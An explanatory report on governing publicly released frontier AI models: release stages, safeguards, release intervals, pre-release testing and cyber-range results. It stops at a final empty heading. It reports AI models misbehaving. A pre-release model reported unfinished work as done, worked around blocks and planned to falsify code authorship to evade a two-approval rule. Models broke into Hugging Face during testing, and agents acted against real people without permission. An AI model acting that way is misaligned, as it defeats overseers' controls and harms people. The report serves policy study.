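# Governance tools for publicly released frontier AI models

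## What does public release mean for a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The best-known are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a progressive US think tank, uses a relative benchmark under which a frontier model must "match or exceed" what the most advanced models of the day can do. According to the article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead clearly in the United States. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build such models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

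Governments pay attention to the release of frontier models because the same skill can be used to help or to harm. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and attackers. Release gives almost anyone access to skills that the developer previously controlled. Around release, governments and developers use testing, limits on access, reporting duties, monitoring for misuse, withdrawal and legal approval, though legal approval is still mostly a proposal. Which of these tools can work depends on where the model is in its life cycle and who has a copy of it.

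### From training to retirement

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026, is a convenient example because its launch happened in steps with known dates. Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of what happens inside a company before a launch.

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model performs well, and it has no clear end point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and that one version, called "helpful only", has no safeguards. At this stage a small number of researchers can run the model, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment with few or no outside connections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment,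 and makes this containment the main measure for the research phase. Only the developer sees what the model does during this phase, and in practice only the developer can stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes one such stop, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models, during which the company hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

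Internal use starts when the developer's own staff and systems begin to work with the model, before outsiders have access. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. It had never run such a review before. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the review did not catch the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks also exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

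So internal use is also a test, and for some failures probably a better one than the formal evaluations. Only the company's own staff can observe it, and outsiders get access to the model only if the company invites them. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, to examine risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. It used their results in its own risk assessment and still made the decision about release itself.

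In the limited preview stage, only selected outside customers or partners can use the model. GPT-5.6 reached this stage on June 26, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI told the government who these partners were. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had intended an open launch and publicly introduced the preview as "bad news".

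During a preview, the provider can monitor how partners use the model and cut off any of them. The government's ability to do either is less clear. It knew the partners' names but could infer little from them about how the partners used the model, and it had made a request that OpenAI could formally have refused. A provider may also never release a model beyond a preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work, and decided against general release.

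General release lets any person or business use the model through an app or a paid interface. The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. After release, the provider can observe a great deal of the model's use because every request passes through its computers. How much it keeps or studies depends partly on policy. When OpenAI used old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how GPT-5.6 would behave, it took them only from users who allow their data to improve its models. Anthropic set a stricter condition for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Users must accept 30 days of data retention, the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A government cannot observe use directly in this way, so it relies on what the provider reports, what the law lets it demand,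 and what its own investigators find.

The provider can still stop all use of the model at this stage, and a government can sometimes force it to. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026 by applying export controls to two Anthropic models.

A developer can also release a model to the public without giving everyone the same version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two forms, Fable with extra safeguards for general use and Mythos with some of them lifted for trusted partners. The company repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these successors, the extra safeguards on Fable block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Calling a model "public" therefore doesn't specify which of its abilities are publicly available.

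Retirement is the last step and is usually uneventful. The provider sets a date, moves its customers to a newer model and stops serving the old one. Nobody outside the provider can use the old model after that, though the provider may well keep the weights and could start serving it again. Retirement rarely removes a dangerous skill from the market, because the replacement is normally better at it.

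### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on computers its provider controls. Users send requests and get answers but never receive a copy of the model, so the provider can add a filter overnight, close an account, block a country or switch the model off.

It also lets the provider change the model under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is a new safety report on altered versions, which OpenAI released with the same safeguards as before. This helps governments because a flaw found after release can be fixed within days, but it also complicates testing. A test result from June describes the June version, so somebody has to decide whether the August version is different enough to test again.

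An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on June 16, 2026. The developer can delete the download page, but neither it nor a court can recall the copies on other people's machines. When someone runs the model on private hardware, no provider has a log of it. Downloaded copies lack any filters that ran on the developer's servers. They keep the refusals trained into the weights, but anyone with some skill and a modest budget can train those out. Public release also lets researchers inspect the model directly, lets a hospital or bank keep its data in-house, and prevents suppliers and foreign governments from cutting off access. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months.

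Hosted and open-weight models overlap a little. Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers, and such a company can monitor and exclude only those customers. A hosted model stays controllable only while its weights stay secret, because its developer could no more control a stolen copy than a downloaded one.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so governance tools that act on the model must be used before publication. The tools that remain afterwards act on people, hosting companies and the systems an attacker might target.

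### Safeguards and system cards

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's safeguards as a stack. The first is training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The two more capable versions, Sol and Terra, also run with activation classifiers, small detectors that monitor the model's internal signals as it writes an answer and can interrupt it. Another system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. Automated checks also look across many conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. The last safeguard is account checks. OpenAI planned to limit the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities to trusted defenders even after general release.

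People get around safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search for general-purpose jailbreaks before the preview.

OpenAI justifies the stack by arguing that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a barrier at each step can stop an attacker who has already got past one. This is sensible as long as the barriers fail for different reasons. If one trick can fool several of them at once, the stack gives less protection than the number of barriers suggests.

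In a system card, a developer reports what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. In the card for GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for both cyber and biological or chemical risk, below its top level, "Critical". It found that in coding tasks the new models went beyond the user's request more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. To predict how the model would behave after release, OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in old ChatGPT conversations and counted the bad replies. From this test it predicted, for instance, that the share of replies with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

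Cards have become very long. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and the Mythos Preview card includes an assessment by a clinical psychiatrist. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, and some mistakes get published. Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card a day after publication because it had come from an older model. The cards still have value, and the GPT-5.6 card includes findings unflattering to OpenAI. For a government, the bigger limitation is timing. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on the day the preview began, too late for an official who wants a say in whether it should begin. Risk assessment covers a longer period than any one card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for it from development through to monitoring after release, and a government that wants those results early needs a body to ask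 for them.

### Official and independent bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, and it also defends the government's most sensitive networks. It is involved in AI policy because of models' cyber abilities, which fall within its expertise. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the federal review of new models, applies to models whose cyber abilities exceed a classified threshold.

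The Commerce Department administers export controls and houses the government's AI testing centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently, the centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's official page now gives its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name changed because federal agencies now say "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, and the new name does not indicate how capable the models are.

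CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, mainly cyber, biological and chemical. It also examines foreign models, including open-weight ones such as GLM-5.2. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after deployment.

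CAISSI is a small organisation for that job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to two White House officials, and by November sources had described an informal arrangement of that kind to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain standing and perhaps money. The Associated Press story also says that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. That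 is no longer quite true, since NIST now lists a CAISSI draft open for comment until February 22, 2027. The draft covers evaluation methods and does not assess any particular company's model.

The UK AI Security Institute is that better-funded counterpart, a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. It has no power to block a release. By contrast, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has statutory authority to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers based outside the EU answer to it through the company that provides their model in Europe, which for Anthropic is an Irish subsidiary.

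METR is a private non-profit in California that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. It can access unreleased models and internal data only when the developer agrees.

### Which tools fit which stage

The table shows how the tools apply at each stage. The last column covers the period after the weights are released, regardless of which stages came before. The table lists legal approval only as a possibility because Executive Order 14409 explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

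| Tool | Internal use | Limited preview | General release, hosted | Open weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | By the developer and invited outsiders | Continues alongside partners' use | Again for each changed version | By anyone, but fixes don't reach existing copies |
| Access limits | Developer chooses which staff and systems | Developer chooses partners, sometimes with government | Account checks, extra abilities for trusted partners | None on downloaded copies |
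| Reporting | Incidents inside the company | Incidents at the company or its partners | Incidents and misuse that the provider finds | Only what the developer hears from others |
| Monitoring | Developer's own logs | Provider's logs | Provider's logs, within privacy rules | Only by companies that host a copy |
| Withdrawal | Pause training or staff access | End partners' access | Restrict or switch off | Remove the official download; copies remain |
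| Legal approval | Possible before internal use begins | Possible before outsiders get access | Possible before the public gets access | Too late; possible only before publication |

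## What does the time between internal use and public release give a government?

The release interval is the time between a frontier model's first internal use and its general release. A government has to act during this interval if it wants to test the model before the public can use it, or to warn hospitals and banks that attackers might use the model against them. In practice officials have less time than this, because they can't start until somebody tells them about the model.

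### How long do models stay inside the company?

Launch dates are public, but outsiders learn when staff began using a model only if the developer mentions it. The table covers six models from 2026 and, for comparison with an earlier period, GPT-4. A dash marks a missing date, though the developer may have published it.

| Model | Internal use began | Limited preview | General release | Time elapsed |
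|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished by August 2022 | — | March 2023 | About seven months from the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None | 42 days to the preview |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | — | June 9, 2026 | — |
| GPT-5.6 | — | June 26, 2026 | Government "green light" on July 8, 2026 | 12 days from preview to green light |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | — | After September 1, 2026 | — |
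| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | — | By November 2026 | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | — | November 9, 2026 | — |

These dates don't show that release intervals are getting shorter. Mythos Preview is the only 2026 model with a starting date, and it never reached general release, so the table has no complete interval for that year. GPT-4's seven months and Mythos Preview's 42 days aren't comparable, because the first figure runs from the end of training to general release, and the second runs from first staff use to a preview for selected partners.

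The gap can also be measured from the first internal use of one model to the public release of another of roughly the same strength. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. Fable 5 came out 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. The public still did not get the hacking skill, because Fable 5's filters pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

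The time between releases is separate from the time a model spends in internal use before release, and for Anthropic it did get shorter. The company launched Fable 5 on June 9, dated the system card for Fable 5.1 September 1, and launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, which leaves gaps of 84 and 69 days. But a developer can work on several models at once, so it could launch one every ten weeks even if each spent six months in internal use. Frequent launches give a government's testers more work, but launch dates don't show how long the testers could have had with each model.

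There is better evidence that developers want to launch quickly. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic says it prioritized the robustness and coverage of its filters "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and left improvements in precision until later. According to the launch announcement, the filters sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. So a developer can save time by accepting a less precise filter, which inconveniences users with harmless questions.

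Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly "soon" but limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. If a developer holds back a model's most dangerous ability, the general release date is a poor guide to when the public will get that ability.

### What fits into the interval?

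Suppose that a developer tells the government about a new model 10 days after internal use begins. Testing takes 30 days (the US government's review of new models is also a 30-day one), the decision takes 7, and defensive work, such as repairing the software that the model can break into, takes 14. All four figures are invented. If each step waits for the one before it, the response takes

10 + 30 + 7 + 14 = 61 days.

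A 90-day release interval leaves 29 days to spare. A 45-day interval is 16 days too short, and the public gets the model two days before the decision on day 47, when the defensive work has not yet started.

The order of the steps matters almost as much as their length. The next table uses the same invented figures and changes only the start time of the work.

| Plan | Days needed | With a 90-day interval | With a 45-day interval |
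|---|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the last | 61 | 29 to spare | 16 too few |
| Developer gives notice on the first day | 51 | 39 to spare | 6 too few |
| Defensive work runs alongside testing | 47 | 43 to spare | 2 too few |
| Both changes | 37 | 53 to spare | 8 to spare |

Earlier notice is probably the easiest improvement, because it requires only a message. Running defensive work alongside testing is harder. Defenders have to start before anyone knows exactly what the model can do, and they may spend the first two weeks repairing the wrong things. A limited preview is one way to do both at once, since defenders can use the model while testers continue to examine it. GPT-5.6's preview lasted 12 days before the government's green light, two days less than the hypothetical 14-day allowance for defensive work.

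Fourteen days is also very optimistic for many organisations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations, including hospitals and water treatment plants, had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If the defensive work took 90 days instead of 14, the whole response would take 137 days, 47 more than a 90-day interval allows.

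The time before public release is most useful when a defence can be put in place quickly and the right people know what to fix. A software company can ship a fix for one flaw within days. A hospital with thousands of old devices can't replace them within any delay a developer would plausibly accept, so the government would have to start preparing hospitals long before a particular model exists.

### Would a longer interval be better?

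A longer interval gives the developer and the government more time to find and correct faults. With Mythos Preview, for example, nearly all the severe incidents happened on earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved", though not entirely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour. If Anthropic had released the first version, the public would have been exposed to those incidents. After internal use began, the company also reported how well the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which led it to decide against general release.

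The opposing argument is that a longer interval also extends the period in which only the developer knows about an ability and can use it. Kwon and Casper (2026) set out much of the reasoning in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They point out that a public model produces evidence its developer does not control: users report problems, researchers analyse the model, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. A model in internal use produces none of this evidence, so regulators may not even know that it exists.

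Developers can also benefit from using a model privately before release. During prerelease testing, the models described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of public use because a company can use its strongest model to build the next one. A government that lengthens the time before release may therefore lengthen the developer's head start over competitors and over the legislators responsible for regulating the technology.

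General release also gives legislators and independent researchers something they can try for themselves, except for the abilities that filters block.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone outside the company knows about the model during the interval. Officials get seven days if a developer keeps a model for six months and tells the government a week before launch, but 45 days if the developer keeps it for only 45 days and gives notice on the first. A longer interval by itself therefore guarantees very little, and a government would usually do better to ask for early notice and access to the model before asking for a longer interval.

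The argument for waiting is also weaker when another developer is close behind. If a rival releases an equally capable model after three weeks, holding one model back for three months keeps the ability from the public for only three weeks. But the extra weeks could be very valuable if no rival is close and the government has a specific defence to complete. This probably has to be judged separately for each ability, because a developer can lead by a year in biology and by a month in hacking.

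### Risks that a release date cannot address

Some harm can happen before the public has the model. The release date does not affect that harm, except that a longer interval before release may mean more internal use.

Kwon and Casper explain why internal use can carry more risk per user than public use. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which lack safeguards. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could use it to cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction.

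A model can also cause trouble when its user means no harm. For its system card, Anthropic used Claude to look for problems in a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, company rules required two human approvals for code that an AI had written. The model planned to record a human as the code's author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it. These are small incidents in a small share of uses, and the company chose them to illustrate the model's weaknesses, but they happened on real company systems before launch.

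Testing also carries risks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims could already cause harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. The article also quotes testers who now get days with a model instead of weeks. This could be because the time between internal use and release has shortened, or because developers give testers access later.

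Theft is another risk before release. Anthropic warns in its system card that a highly capable state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without their safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not think such attackers were prioritising this.

To reduce these risks, a government would have to influence security, permissions and monitoring inside the company. Postponing a launch by a month does not change any of these. Some laws already cover internal use, but they have gaps.

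### Why does the same number of days mean less when progress speeds up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier moves by

14 × 90/365 ≈ 3.5 points

during a 90-day interval. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same 90 days cover about 7 points.

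The forum post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* estimates scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read by eye from a chart in Anthropic's version of the index. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, but on Anthropic's, about 8 points separated a model it sold to everyone from one it withheld from general release. A gap of 7 points between what a developer uses and what the public has seen could therefore matter a lot.

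Faster progress therefore makes it harder for governments to have enough time to respond while keeping the gap between internal and public models small. At the doubled pace, keeping the gap at 3.5 points would mean cutting the interval from 90 days to 45, which is too short for the 61-day response. Keeping the interval at 90 days would leave enough time but double the gap. Governments can avoid this conflict only by responding faster or seeing models earlier.

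Points are also an imperfect measure of danger. A model could gain 7 points mostly by getting better at mathematics and programming, without raising any public health concerns. Another might gain only 2 points but complete an attack that earlier models always stopped halfway through. Even with a rule based on points, officials would still need tests of specific dangerous abilities.

Between August and October 2026, METR studied whether progress at Anthropic had really doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would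 not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The estimate covers tasks with a clear right answer, and METR was unsure how far it extends to messier work. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the public Epoch index, on which scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The doubled pace in the calculation above is therefore a plausible case for one company, not a measurement of the whole industry.

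METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. That is close to a serious threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is two years of progress in one year for reasons related to automated research. In June, the system card for Fable 5 had reported no sustained doubling due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

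The June system card would have given a government a reassuring answer about a situation that was changing within months. The government would also struggle to check the newer answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public, and any official without access like METR's, must take METR's judgement largely on trust.

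### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. They said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. Those standards use newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

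The companies had told the US government first and had consulted it on what to disclose and when. Three days before their statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in that second notice, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, because the NSA's networks carry secrets that must last for decades, but the agencies did not explain the difference in either notice.

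Only the developers had access to the models when the models found the weaknesses, so general release played no part in the discovery. Officials could prepare because the companies chose to report the weaknesses. The amount of time this gave the government is undisclosed. The companies wrote that the discoveries came in "recent months" and that they reported them "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates and their methods, so outsiders cannot work out how many days passed between discovery and notice.

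The defensive work here takes far longer than the 14 days in the invented example. Both companies, which are rich and know exactly what the problem is, brought their own move to post-quantum methods forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which ends 207 days after the announcement. Replacing the 14 days with 207 lengthens the invented response to 254 days. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies much later deadlines. They must move their most important systems by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for digital signatures, and finish everything by 2035.

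Migrating to new cryptography may also fail to prevent some of the harm, because it can't protect messages that were recorded before the change. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt once they can.

The companies had a simpler decision in July about whether to publish their methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in detail how Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use, so outside experts could check the work at little risk. Publishing a working attack on cryptography in use today would help attackers at once, while most defenders would need months or years to react.

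However, secrecy will last only for a limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. The companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. Those safeguards make the models less dangerous to release, but they have no effect on models that foreign laboratories train themselves.

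The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already replacing its old methods and could test the new ones before depending on them. His argument is strongest when outside cryptographers can see the attacks. Days before the December announcements, Anthropic had shared other research with the government and a group of outside cryptographers, and then published it for others to examine. That research concerned the lattice mathematics behind some of the newer methods.

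Operators have much less information about the December weaknesses. The NSA's guidance is to remove several methods that the government has not approved for its most sensitive systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, but it does not identify any of them as broken. A bank that can afford to replace only half of its systems next year would have to choose which half without knowing where the weakness is.

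## What can testing before release establish?

Pre-release evaluations measure a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. They can show that a model is dangerous far more convincingly than they can show that it is safe. If a model breaks into a network during a test, the testers know it can do so under those conditions, but they learn much less if it fails, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have changed the outcome.

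On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

### How does an evaluation work?

Testers start by choosing a harm and a threshold, the level of ability at which somebody should act. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's top level for cyberattacks, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Anyone can debate this definition because it is public, whereas the US government's threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified.

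A test's result can depend on what the tester counts as a hardened target. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model got into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be true because the targets differed, but an official who read only one could misjudge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

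Next, the testers need the model, usually in several versions. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, describes the versions it tested in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had its biological classifiers, the filters that run alongside the model, switched off. A "railfree" version had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full set that the public would get. Only the developer can supply the first two, so an outsider with an ordinary paid account can't do the same work.

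The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, adjust the instructions and let it work for a long time. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on easier hacking tasks and up to 50 million on harder ones. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but kept control of its own methods.

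Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what someone could do with it after stealing the weights or getting past every filter, while testing with them on measures what an ordinary user gets. In one SecureBio test, an AI agent tries to get around the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. The version without safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with full safeguards refused every request. Neither result is much use alone, because the first exaggerates what the public can do with the model and the second depends entirely on the safeguards working.

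A score also needs something to compare it with. On a test of practical virology questions, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% right, compared with 21.6% for human experts, but it was only about three percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. The comparison with experts helps testers judge whether a model could give an amateur expert help, and the comparison with the earlier model helps them judge whether this release increases the risk. In hacking, testers often compare completion times instead. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds for a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

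The last step is reporting the results, often more than once. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13. The model was released on November 17, and SecureBio published a summary on December 2. The public summary is useful to researchers, but only the private reports came early enough to affect the launch.

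### The UK cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. AISI describes its ranges as chains of hosts, services and weaknesses that begin where an attacker first gets into the network. The designers of its earlier range, The Last Ones, planted a weak route for models to find. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range.

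AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

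| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | — | — |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used those figures, but the medians better reflect a typical attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

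GPT-5.6 Sol's failure fits OpenAI's earlier findings. The company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the model could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, finishing four days before general release, and published the results two weeks after release. It probably tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol after they were released. AISI built its harder ranges after the April result, and five months of work would have taken it into September. GPT-6 Astra was released on September 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been on sale since July. Only the GPT-6.2 Astra test was clearly a pre-release evaluation, and the other two models mainly provided a comparison for it.

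### What does the result mean for real networks?

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a real team would have stopped the attack. A team might notice an attack that lasts 15 hours and disconnect the affected machines, or it might miss the attack, for example on a weekend. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the category Irregular calls evasion its success rate was only 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. The ability to attack networks seems to have improved more than the ability to avoid detection.

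A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The mistake is less serious because real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee, but the result is weak evidence about whether the models could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

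Other differences from a real network could make the task easier or harder. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer systems to search but also fewer possible ways in. They had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools or look up recent flaws. AISI has good reason to be careful about internet access. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that in an earlier evaluation, with open internet access and some safety filters off, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

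AISI's finding is still serious. With safeguards off and a foothold inside the network, GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over a small, well-designed network that nobody is actively defending, for about the price of a hotel room. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI also stresses that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. They therefore don't show that a member of the public could do the same with the released model.

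### How rare a failure can a test rule out?

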